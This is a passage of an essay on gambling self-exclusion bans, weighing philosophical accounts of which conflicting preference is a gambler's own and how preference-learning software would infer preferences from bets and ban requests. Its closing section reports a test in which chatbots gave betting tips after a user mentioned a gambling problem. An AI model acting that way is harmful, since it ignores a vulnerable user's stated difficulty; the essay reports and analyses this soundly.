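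The same change of mind can have different results depending on a country's rules. Suppose Anna asked to be banned from gambling for six months and changed her mind after four. In Australia she could see a doctor, sign a declaration and be betting about a week later. In Sweden she would have to wait two more months, and in Britain she would have to wait two more months and then make a phone call. In Germany she would stay banned for life unless she applied in writing to end the ban.

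## Philosophical arguments over which preference is the gambler's own

A law can give Anna's ban priority over her attempt to bet without settling which she really wants. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates in the *Odyssey* know which Ulysses to trust. The staff of a betting site face the same question about Anna in week three.

People who side with the ban may be making any of three claims: that Anna has a second-order preference, such as a wish not to be moved by her desire to bet; that this wish is more truly hers than the desire is; or that operators should enforce it. Each claim needs its own argument. Anna might have the wish only because her parents taught her that gambling is a sin, and then it might be less her own than the desire. And nobody may lock a woman in her study until she finishes her novel, even if finishing it is her deepest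 wish, so showing that the wish is Anna's own isn't enough to show that operators should enforce it.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known argument that the preference for the ban is the gambler's own comes from Frankfurt's 1971 essay, which Watson reprints with his own criticism of it in *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. He distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take any. If he also wanted the craving to move him to take the drug, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

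If Anna wants the urge to bet to go away only as she would want an itch to go away, she has a second-order desire, but if she wants her desire to stay at home to be the one she acts on, she has a second-order volition.

Frankfurt describes three drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, but Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict has made the desire to abstain more truly his own, and can therefore say that the craving moves him against his will.

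Anna's 180 evenings of betting fit all three. Her ban makes it unlikely that she was a willing addict when she asked for it, but she could still have been a wanton. Frankfurt's wantons can reason about how to get what they want, and on the night of her loss Anna may have wanted to stop losing more than anything else. She would then have registered, as she usually bet, because of her strongest desire at the time.

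Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. win2day's self-excluders reported little deliberation, which is a reason to doubt that their second-order volitions deserve much authority, but is no evidence that they lacked them.

### Does a higher-order desire have more authority?

If a gambler's desire to bet is her own only when she wants to have it, that second desire may also be her own only when she wants to have it. Long quotes an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who wants cream cake, wishes he didn't like it because he is vain about his figure, and wishes he were less vain. Elster then wonders whether he wishes to be less vain only when he wants cake. Similarly, Anna might wish she didn't want to bet because she minds what her sister thinks, and also wish she minded less.

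Frankfurt accepts that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but he thinks a person can end it without being arbitrary. In his example, someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment. He has decided that no further question about it remains, and the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels.

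Watson finds this reply arbitrary. He argues that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority to settle the conflict. People could care as little about which of their second-order desires wins as a wanton cares about which of his cravings does. And if decisive commitment is what matters, higher-order desires are unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action.

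Anna's case makes Frankfurt's reply look even weaker. If a commitment must survive temptation to be decisive, hers wasn't, and hardly anyone who needs a ban could make a decisive commitment. If it only has to be free of reservations at the time, her decision to bet in week three may have been just as decisive.

Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking it at all worth doing. Roughly, people's values are the aims and principles that they would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good life. Watson thinks people usually ask first which course of action is most worth taking, and only later, if at all, which desire they want to act on.

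Watson's view describes many ban requests better than Frankfurt's does. Anna may have asked herself how she ought to spend her evenings without considering her desires. The woman saving for a flat has no opinion about her desires, but her plan not to gamble until spring may still express what she values. On Watson's view, then, a preference can be more truly someone's own without being second-order.

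Watson also observes that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts. In week three Anna may sincerely believe the bet is worth making, although she believed the opposite the day before and will again the day after. He thinks such a person is likely to feel, when calm, that she should guard against the desire, and a ban is a good way to do that.

But Watson warns that upbringing can produce attitudes that only seem like values. A person may feel that divorce is wicked and yet see no good reason to stay married. If Anna's shame about gambling is like this, her ban expresses what others taught her rather than what she values. The origin of her desire to bet may be doubtful too. Watson objects that Frankfurt's theory can't deal with indoctrination, since the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have exactly the will they want. A gambler who is happy with her betting because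 of years of personal offers might also have the will she wants.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, as quoted by Long, avoids the regress by defining autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect critically on their first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. He sees no need to test each second-order preference against a third, as long as the person can reflect and does so without interference such as manipulation. In 1976 Dworkin had also required people's motives to match the ones they identified with, but he later dropped this condition. He also defends self-binding, because being tied to the mast at his own request helps Ulysses shape his own life.

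A test of persons does little to help staff who must choose between two requests from the same person. Anna presumably has this capacity both when she registers and when she tries to bet. Long adds that a person may be able to reflect on most subjects but not on gambling. He cites a study in which positive framing strongly affected the financial decisions of people with gambling disorder, but they were no more susceptible to framing than anyone else in medical decisions.

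### A will that extends over time

Levy (2006), in *Autonomy and Addiction*, offers a different reason to side with the ban. He argues that addicts choose, but that addiction prevents them from integrating their lives around a single idea of what is good. As Long explains the theory, people normally become more unified as they mature, and learn to give future goods their proper weight. On this view, an unwilling addict's preference for the drug is temporary and so doesn't reflect her will. Levy identifies the agent with the part of her that plans ahead and overrides her other impulses by what he calls "strong-arm tactics".

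Registering for a ban is certainly coercive. But Long asks how staff could know which preference is the temporary one, since a gambler's desire to bet may be much older than her desire to stop. Anna, for example, bet on 180 evenings and then stayed away for about three weeks.

One can answer that a frequent desire differs from a lasting plan. Each of Anna's 180 decisions to bet may have concerned only that evening, whereas her request covered about 180 evenings at once. Long would reply that a lasting plan need not favour abstinence. A woman committed for life to pleasure and risk might ban herself on one frightened night. Preferring her ban because it is prudent would then impose somebody else's values on her.

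This is a good objection to assuming that the planning self always wants to abstain, but Levy's basic idea can survive it. An observer could ask which preference fits the rest of the person's life, which the bets alone don't show. If Anna keeps betting money she has saved for a course, her ban probably belongs to her longer plan. If she has arranged her work and friendships around gambling and is pleased with the result, the ban may be what interrupts that plan.

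Levy argues in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* that addicts choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances, and that joining a treatment programme is not one of them. By the same reasoning, Anna's judgement might be sound on an ordinary morning and unreliable late at night with a betting site open. Levy adds in *Autonomy, responsibility and the oscillation of preference* that ordinary incentives influence what addicts do, so one can't dismiss the attempt in week three as a reflex.

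In *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, Savulescu and Foddy challenge the assumption that addiction weakens self-control. In Stephen Kershnar's summary, they treat addictive desires as strong, regular appetites and hold that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. This is a useful warning against assuming that heavy gamblers secretly want to stop. It is less convincing when applied to someone who has asked to be banned, because she has given at least some evidence that she values something else.

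### Long's argument against autonomy as the basis for bans

Long argues that the only advantage self-exclusion can have over a forced ban is respect for the gambler's autonomy. A forced ban treats an adult as a child and relies on somebody else's opinion of how she should live. For self-exclusion to avoid this, the staff who refuse Anna must act on her preferences, not their own. Her two preferences conflict, so Long looks for a reason, independent of any view about gambling, to follow the earlier one.

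One possible reason is that Anna is incapable of making a proper decision in week three. Long replies that this would make her request irrelevant, because staff should refuse an incapable gambler whether or not she has registered. If she is capable, her wish to bet deserves respect.

Standing and Lawlor point out in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that competence comes in degrees, whereas this dilemma treats it as all or nothing. A patient may meet the usual standard of competence to refuse treatment and still be less competent than when she agreed to it in advance. Similarly, Anna in week three might be too clear-headed for a stranger to overrule, but less clear-headed than when she registered. Her impairment and her earlier request might then together justify refusing her, even though neither would be enough alone.

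*Addiction, Competence and Coercion* (2014) supports this answer. It argues that the standard tests of competence miss the capacity people lose in addiction, which is to regulate what they consume. It also holds that treating addicts against their will is justified only when the addiction is extremely severe and threatens great harm. Many gamblers must be impaired to some degree without coming near that threshold, and for them an earlier request could justify intervening when the impairment alone would not. But the request can do this only if the gambler was thinking more clearly when she registered, and Anna may not have been, since she had just lost a lot of money.

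Long next considers the theories that rank one preference as more truly the gambler's own. His main objection is that a gambler may request self-exclusion without reflection. He borrows another example from Elster, covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage. An infatuated couple may choose it without much thought, and one of them may later have well-considered reasons to divorce. Similarly, a gambler whose spouse threatens to leave might sign up for self-exclusion although, on reflection, he wants to live as a gambler.

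Staff can't see these motives. They also can't apply a theory that judges a preference by its history. John Christman, for example, argues that a desire is not fully someone's own if she would reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Long concludes that staff must assume the self-exclusion request and the attempt to bet are equally autonomous.

That conclusion seems too strong. Regulators may know something about customers in general even when staff know nothing about one customer's motives. If requests for bans are reflective more often than attempts to break them, enforcing the bans will respect autonomy more often than letting gamblers break them. Regulators could also make requests more likely to be reflective without taking a view on gambling, for example by letting people register in private, away from an angry spouse.

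However, nobody has measured how often requests and attempts are reflective. Regulators still have to weigh wrongly refusing a gambler against wrongly admitting one, which is hard without a view about gambling's harm. Long's conclusion therefore still holds in a weaker form.

### Contracts never to self-exclude

A neutral rule that always enforced the earlier choice would also enforce promises never to self-exclude. Long compares such promises with selling oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill rejected slave contracts because the slave gives up all future freedom, whereas a self-excluded gambler gives up one activity. Long answers that the difference is only one of degree, since even a slave keeps his own will and a master can make him act happy but not be happy. The philosopher Robert Nozick accepted the consequences of neutrality. He thought a free society would let people sell themselves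 into slavery and also let them commit themselves permanently never to do so.

Long also considers allowing only commitments that leave people with the most autonomy overall. He objects that nobody could work out which commitments those are, because it would require predicting every choice that each option opens or closes. That leaves a rule that always follows the later choice, which would prevent slavery but also make bans impossible. He concludes that self-exclusion has to rest on a judgement that not gambling is better than gambling, at least for the person who asked for the ban.

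The law can justifiably treat commitments differently even if they differ only in degree. It could enforce only those that are limited in time and scope, that people choose separately from any other transaction, and that don't profit the other party. Under this rule, the law would enforce a six-month ban but not a slavery contract or a casino's standard clause, and the rule wouldn't have to mention whether gambling is good or bad.

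The rule would still allow some commitments that regulators would probably reject. Suppose a professional poker player bans himself after every bad week and always regrets it. He might sensibly ask a register to make him wait seven days before any future ban takes effect. A neutral rule should let him, but few regulators would want to turn him away if he asked for help on the night he was losing his house. They would refuse his request because they think a week of gambling could do him much more harm than a week without it. Long is therefore right that self-exclusion as it exists isn't neutral, but he hasn't shown that respect for autonomy provides no reason to enforce a ban.

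*Binding the Self* (2023) suggests a test that doesn't favour either the earlier choice or abstinence. A person's earlier request has authority only insofar as it expresses the values she still holds better than her later request does. The ban has authority over Anna in week three if she still cares about her savings and the urge has pushed them out of her mind, but loses it if she has come to think that gambling is a fine way to spend her evenings. The poker player's scheme would have to pass the same test.

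This seems a better account of what makes a preference Anna's own than ranking her preferences by order or date. Staff still couldn't apply it to a customer logging in at midnight, so a law based on it would have to use rough substitutes, such as whether the customer repeats her request after a delay.

### A stated wish about how to settle the conflict

According to Long, the philosopher John Davis would say that Anna has a third preference in addition to her preferences for and against betting. When she registered, she foresaw that the two might conflict and stated which should win. Davis calls this a resolution preference, and he thinks respecting her autonomy means following it. On his view, staff don't have to judge her motives or decide which preference is wiser or of a higher order, because she has already told them what to do.

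Long replies that the regress starts again. In week three, Anna can say that she has a new resolution preference for tonight's wish to win. She would then need a further preference to choose between her two resolution preferences, and she could change her mind about that one too. Davis accepts that nobody can respect the autonomy of a person whose resolution preferences conflict, but says "that is his problem, not ours". Long asks why helping a gambler avoid gambling is then our problem.

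Long's reply works in fewer cases than he suggests, because a gambler can want to bet without wanting the bet to override the ban. Anna may try the site hoping to get in and still think that sites should refuse her on nights like this. The self-excluder in Sweden who was relieved to have given up control might well agree. Such a gambler has only one resolution preference, so there is no regress.

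Suppose Anna does say that tonight's wish should win, but would take that back in the morning. Long is right that her two resolution preferences then have the same form, so something else has to decide between them. A cooling-off period does this by favouring the one that lasts. This requires no opinion about gambling, but it does assume that lasting preferences deserve more weight than brief ones, which is a weaker value judgement than Long's.

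If Anna has thought about it for two months and consistently believes that she was wrong to bind herself, her earlier resolution preference can't justify keeping her out. A ban with a fixed minimum term would keep her out anyway. Davis's idea therefore gives good support to bans that people can end by repeating a request, and much less to bans that they can't end early.

His later paper, *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008), concerns people with episodic mental illness who agree to treatment in advance and then refuse it while competent. It argues that carers respect a patient's autonomy by letting her shape her circumstances over time, because she will live with the consequences. This is a good reason to offer bans, since without one Anna can control each evening only when it arrives. But in week three she still has more than five months of the ban to live through, so the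 same reasoning gives her some claim to change it.

### Doubts about the planning self

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, lists gambling among the activities in which people behave as if two selves took turns being in charge. He contrasts this with ordinary changes of mood, where a person acts like a fair manager of all her moods. Someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally asks for a hotel room with a television, but someone in conflict with herself expects the same desire and asks for a room without one. Schelling thinks there is no manager in this second case, and anyone who helps is taking sides between the two selves.

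Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab, whose crew hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because he would thank the crew if he were Ahab. He then realised that his thanks would prove little, since he might also be grateful if somebody hurt another man to save his life, and that wouldn't show they had done right. Anna's approval of her ban a year later is weak evidence for a similar reason. By then she has the benefits and no longer has to get through the evenings when she wanted to bet.

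Schelling also admits that he is not impartial. He writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never gets to argue for its preference. Writing about gambling has much the same bias, since few people write philosophy or draft regulations during a losing streak.

In a footnote, he reports Elster's suggestion for choosing the authentic self. Typically, one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which cares only about the present episode. Elster takes this difference as a reason to side with the planner. Anna's attempt to log in to a licensed site involved no obvious planning, so the suggestion favours her ban. But if she had opened an account with an unlicensed foreign site the day before she registered, to have somewhere to bet, both sides of her would have been planning, and Elster's test would not distinguish between them.

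Schelling observed that a person couldn't make it a legal offence to sell drink to his weaker self. Gambling law now comes close to allowing this, since British operators risk prosecution if they ignore a gambler's self-exclusion. Schelling didn't assume that enforcing people's vows to abstain would do them good. He thought that if people mostly made these vows in haste or disgust, a wise legal system might excuse people from keeping them. He called this an empirical question, and the evidence on gambling self-exclusion is still mixed.

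Some economists try to work out what people would have chosen if their reasoning had been free of psychological distortions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this method in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes a rational agent, the economists' version of the planning self, trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks.

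An inconsistency between choices doesn't reveal which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but neither figure is obviously correct.

A second experiment is closer to Anna's situation. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. All of them were planning ahead, but their choices still depended on how they felt at the time. Anna's request after a heavy loss could depend on her mood in the same way. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that a choice made in advance is a considered one.

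Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. A gambler who bets because she expects to break even, but will lose money, may be making a similar mistake. A gambler who knows the odds and enjoys the evening is not making that mistake, even if she wished the day before that she would stay at home.

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman apply these doubts to policy. They object that when a person's patient and impatient preferences conflict, policymakers usually assume without argument that the patient ones are real. They also argue that officials rarely know how strong a person's bias is, or what she already does to control it. If Anna already leaves her bank card with her sister on Fridays, a rule designed for people with no such habit could restrict her more than she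 needs.

This is a stronger argument against forced bans than against self-exclusion, because Anna chose both the restriction and its length. But it also counts against the German rule that extends her ban beyond the six months she asked for.

### Discounting a choice only on evidence

In a 2009 paper, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way to judge welfare without assuming a true self. They start by counting all of a person's choices, including those that conflict. They treat one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the timing or wording of the choice.

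In the earlier example of present bias, a bet causes Anna 10 units of harm the next day, and she gives future events half weight. The table shows how she evaluates bets that give different amounts of enjoyment.

| Enjoyment from the bet | Value the day before | Value on the night | Ranking when both choices count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −1 | Not betting is better |
| 6 | −2 | +1 | No ranking |
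| 12 | +1 | +7 | Betting is better |

Bernheim and Rangel's starting point gives no ranking for the bets she would want a ban to stop, those that give between 5 and 10 units of enjoyment. It therefore supports neither the planning self nor the self that bets.

Bernheim and Rangel then allow an analyst to leave out a choice if there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misunderstood her options or processed information badly. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel pointed to research suggesting that environmental cues can make the brain exaggerate how rewarding a drug will be. A choice influenced by such a cue may be a poor guide to what the person wants.

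This criterion answers part of the criticism by Infante and colleagues, because the analyst needs evidence of a specific failure and can't discount a choice just for being impatient. But it works best for factual errors. If Anna overestimated her chance of winning in week three, an analyst can compare her estimate with the odds. If she simply cared more about that night than she had the day before, the analyst can't point to any fact to show that she cared too much.

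Heimer and colleagues' laboratory test for choosing between plans and play came from this line of research, but applying it to Anna would require information that betting companies don't usually have. An analyst would want to know what she believed about the odds, whether a promotion prompted her to log in, and whether she was in the trance-like state that some gamblers with serious problems describe. Evidence of a mistaken belief, a prompt or a trance would justify giving her attempt to bet less weight as a sign of what is good for her. It wouldn't show that she has a second-order preference, and operators would need a further reason to refuse her bet.

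The same standard applies to Anna's request for a ban. If she registered within minutes of her loss, convinced that she had ruined herself when she had lost a week's wages, the analyst might have to leave out the request as well as the bet. The record would then contain no choice reliable enough to show which preference was her own, and the best evidence would be a choice she made on a calm day, knowing how much she had lost.

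## What a preference-learning system infers from a ban and from bets

A preference-learning system is software that uses a person's choices, statements or other behaviour to estimate what they want. Video sites use such systems to decide what to recommend. A system with access to Anna's account would have the same conflicting evidence as casino staff and judges, but it would have to turn that evidence into numbers, so its designer would have to write down assumptions that people usually leave unstated.

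A common technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a score for each action in each situation, and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and estimates the reward that would explain it. This requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule assumes that a person probably picks the better option but sometimes makes a random mistake.

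### Anna's bets as a noisy preference

The numbers in Anna's example are invented. Let *r* be how much more she values an evening of betting than an evening without it, and suppose she bets with probability

P(bet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*r*))

She would bet half the time if *r* were 0, and less than half if *r* were negative. She bet on 180 of 200 evenings, or 90 per cent, so the best estimate is *r* = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The other 20 evenings count as slips.

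If the system counts her ban request as one more evening without a bet, she has bet on 180 of 201 occasions and *r* falls only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.15. But a six-month ban covers about 180 evenings. If the system counts the request as 180 refusals, *r* falls to −0.1, which cancels the preference for betting inferred from the previous 200 evenings.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify the options and what each would have led to. If someone switches off a robot when she could have let it carry on, for example, the robot should infer that she preferred it to stop. On this approach, Anna chose six months without betting over six months of her usual evenings.

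In their formula, the chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its total reward multiplied by a reliability factor, *c*. If *r* is 2.2, six months of Anna's usual evenings are worth about 356 units more than a ban (180 × 0.9 × 2.2). With *c* = 1, the chance that she would ask for the ban is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. Since she did ask, the system has to reject *r* = 2.2, and the value that best fits both the bets and the request is close to zero. But Jeon and colleagues allow a different *c* for each type of feedback. With *c* = 0.01 for ban requests, the chance rises to about 3 per cent, so the request is unlikely but compatible with *r* = 2.2. Anna's record doesn't show which value of *c* is right.

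Their formula for combining feedback also assumes that observations are independent given the reward. Anna's evenings probably aren't, since the Australian customers described earlier were more likely to bet the day after they had bet. Her 180 bets may therefore contain much less information than 180 independent decisions would.

Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of feedback type, which they call meta-choice, is itself informative. Anna chose a six-month ban when she could have set a deposit limit or taken ten days off, which suggests that she wanted to do more than spend slightly less in a week. But this inference works only if she knew about the other tools, and many gamblers don't.

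### Bets that a person makes without wanting to

So far, the system has no way to represent a bet that Anna makes against her own wishes, except as a random slip. A designer can add a term *t* for temptation:

P(bet) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* + *t*)))

Now *r* is the value she places on betting apart from the temptation, *t*, and her 180 bets show only that *r* + *t* is about 2.2. She may be a contented bettor with *r* = 2.2 and *t* = 0, or she may have *r* = −1 and *t* = 3.2, which means she would rather not bet but gives in nine nights out of ten. Both predict the same record. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because another 2,000 evenings of data would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate *r* from *t*.

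Even a negative *r* would show only a first-order preference against betting. The formula leaves out whether Anna also wishes *t* were smaller, which would be a second-order preference.

Other formulas have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can fit any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For Anna, that gives −0.1 for betting and −2.3 for not betting, and the difference is again 2.2. The first estimate of her preference therefore only restated her betting frequency. It would predict more evenings like the last 200 very well, but it might fail if, for example, the site stopped sending her offers.

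When choices unfold over time, an observer may also be unable to tell whether a person values an action for itself or for what it leads to. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity is a property of the model, not a flaw in any particular estimation method, so collecting more of the same data doesn't resolve it.

Different data can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments that differ enough. For Anna, a useful second environment would be one in which she has to book her bets a day ahead. Suppose she books a bet on 27 days out of 100, and that temptation affects only immediate bets, as in the theory of present bias. Then *r* is about −1 and *t* is about 3.2. These estimates depend on the assumption that a choice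 made in advance is free of temptation. There is reason to doubt this, because the workers in the snack study chose next week's snack according to how hungry they were today.

The standard methods also assume that people's beliefs about the odds are correct. The sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' study expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar bet. A system that assumed they knew the odds would infer that they enjoyed betting enough to pay that much for it.

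### Software that expects people to be inconsistent

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build such failings into the software. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

The software models many possible people, each with some combination of preferences, beliefs, randomness in their choices and discounting of the future. Each may be naive or sophisticated about that discounting. The software then calculates how well each combination explains the observed behaviour.

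They tested it on a simulated town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive walker sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker with the same preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Like a ban, the detour is informative because someone happy to eat doughnuts would have little reason to take it.

In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and took the detour to the cafe on the third. The software gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the cafe.

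This is a good demonstration that the option someone chooses less often can be the one she prefers, but it is a weaker test of accuracy. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so the volunteers may have been evenly split. The software's agreement with onlookers shows only that it judges the walker as people would, and both could be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses.

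When the volunteers didn't know what the walker believed, they explained the trips less often by temptation than by an ordinary preference or a mistaken belief, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open. Similarly, Anna may have made her request because she had just learned something about the odds.

### What one ban request adds

To use Anna's request, the system needs to know how often different kinds of people ask for bans. Suppose that 30 per cent of people with a negative *r* would ask for one over some period, compared with 2 per cent of people with a positive *r*. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Anna's *r* is negative is now

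0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) = 94%

Some people who are happy to bet ask for a ban to spite an operator or satisfy a partner. About a quarter of the self-excluders on win2day and Winamax gave a complaint about the operator as a reason. If such requests raise the 2 per cent to 10, the answer falls to 75 per cent. The starting assumption matters at least as much:

| Chance of a ban request if *r* is positive | Result if a negative *r* was 50% likely beforehand | Result if it was 10% likely beforehand |
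|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 63% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% |

Anna's bets and her request are the same in all four cases. The designer's model of who asks for bans determines how much weight the request gets, and nobody has measured the rates it needs. The closest figures are Bijker and colleagues' estimates that the highest-risk gamblers are 29 times as likely to self-exclude as low-risk ones, but these group people by how much gambling harms them, not by whether they want to gamble.

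How much Anna's attempt to bet in week three changes the estimate also depends on the model. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a positive *r* try to bet during a ban. If 40 per cent of those with a negative *r* also try, her attempt lowers the probability that her *r* is negative only from 94 to 91 per cent. If just 5 per cent of them try, it falls to 56 per cent. Studies of venue bans have found breach rates from 8 to 59 per cent without separating the two groups, so neither assumption is clearly wrong.

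### Why the system can't learn the model from behaviour alone

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a system can't separate what people want from how they make mistakes using behaviour alone, however much data it has. The paper describes a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

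Three absurd explanations fit Anna's behavior, whatever she does. She may want whatever she is doing at each moment, so that she wanted the bets, then the ban, then the attempt to get around it. She may want nothing and act from a fixed routine. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and reliably choose the worst option.

A system can't work out whether Anna loves betting or hates it by choosing the simplest explanation of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the person's behavior. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation also produces another that is about as simple.

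Their argument that sensible explanations are more complicated is partly informal, and measures of simplicity depend on the programming language. The basic result doesn't depend on that argument or on any measure of simplicity. The result assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation wouldn't help.

This applies to ban requests as well as bets, because asking for a ban is also behaviour. The request is evidence that the person prefers not to bet only if the system assumes something like "people usually ask for what they want". Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Evans and colleagues' software has one built in. It treats an option's value before discounting as the person's real preference, which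 favours the planning self before the software has processed any data.

### Learning from time spent

Commercial systems often rely on engagement, meaning clicks, views and time spent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how these measures can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. Their model concerns online media, but it also applies to a betting site.

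Suppose each round of betting is worth 2.5 to Anna until she has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each round also takes time worth 1 to her elsewhere. After she has had enough, each round has a probability *p* of pulling her straight into another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this probability moreishness. On average, she then plays *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds that she doesn't want.

| Rounds she wants | Rounds she doesn't want | Total rounds | Net value to her |
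|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The site's records look the same in the first two cases. If the site makes its games more moreish, she plays more and gets less out of it, until visiting leaves her worse off than staying away. She then quits. The company sees steady growth until her sudden exit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

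A ban after months of heavy betting looks similar. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to visit, so she can stay away without a ban. Anna apparently couldn't rely on her thoughtful side to keep her away. Kleinberg and colleagues also explicitly treat the long-run self's preferences as the actual ones.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect quick, emotional reactions because these reactions are so frequent. Considered decisions are rare, so a system that weights every action equally will mostly learn from impulses.

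In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) concludes that recommendation software can't discover second-order desires from behaviour and should ask users what they want. He cites an experiment in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and kept using the limits to the end without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Records of these participants' earlier phone use would not have shown that they wanted to use their phones less.

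People can also try to correct the software through their behaviour, but this is hard work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides whether to open an item but can't control how long she then spends on it. If she would spend 40 minutes on a tempting item and 10 on a better one, and the software maximises minutes, she has to refuse the tempting item more than three-quarters of the time before recommending the better one yields more minutes. Doing so is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead.

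Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for the user, makes this much easier. A ban request is similar, because it takes some effort and gives the gambler no immediate pleasure. But in his model only the user's rational side can press the button, whereas real gamblers can also ask for a ban when they are angry or frightened.

### Self-exclusion as a training label

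Gambling researchers already train models on account data, mostly to find customers with gambling problems. Each model learns to predict an answer, called a label. The review protocol *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a study by Auer and Griffiths that used online casino players' own reports of gambling problems as the label. The study's two algorithms scored 0.73 and 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. Other models predict later high-risk gambling from a customer's first seven days.

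Some models instead learn to predict which customers will self-exclude. Operators already record self-exclusions and their dates, so they don't need a survey to label the data. Self-exclusion is also something the customer did to restrict herself, whereas a label such as heavy losses reflects only what an outsider considers harmful.

But the label misses most high-risk customers. On a hypothetical site with 1,000 customers in the highest-risk category and 49,000 at low risk, Bijker and colleagues' rates imply that 152 high-risk and about 260 low-risk customers would have self-excluded. Most of the positive examples would be low-risk customers, and 848 high-risk customers would count as negative examples. The low-risk rate is very uncertain, so the share of low-risk customers among the positive examples could be higher or lower.

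The label also combines every motive for asking, and more betting data may not separate them, as Luquiens and colleagues found with poker players.

A high score from such a model means that customers who bet this way often ask for bans, not that this particular customer wants one. If an operator restricts her because of the score, the restriction is closer to a third-party ban than to self-exclusion, even though the model learned from people who chose their own bans.

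### Chatbots and people who mention a gambling problem

A small version of Anna's conflict arises when someone mentions a gambling problem to a general-purpose chatbot and then asks it for betting tips. Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025) summarises a test in which a CNET journalist asked for sports betting advice, asked a question that referred to a gambling problem, and then asked for betting advice again. ChatGPT and Gemini both gave him tips without acknowledging the second question.

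Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, told CNET that the models had probably given more weight to the first request for betting advice than to the question about problem gambling. If so, the failure resembles the first estimate of Anna's preference, in which the request for a ban hardly counted against the bets. The test was informal, and both companies have since replaced the models, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is now.

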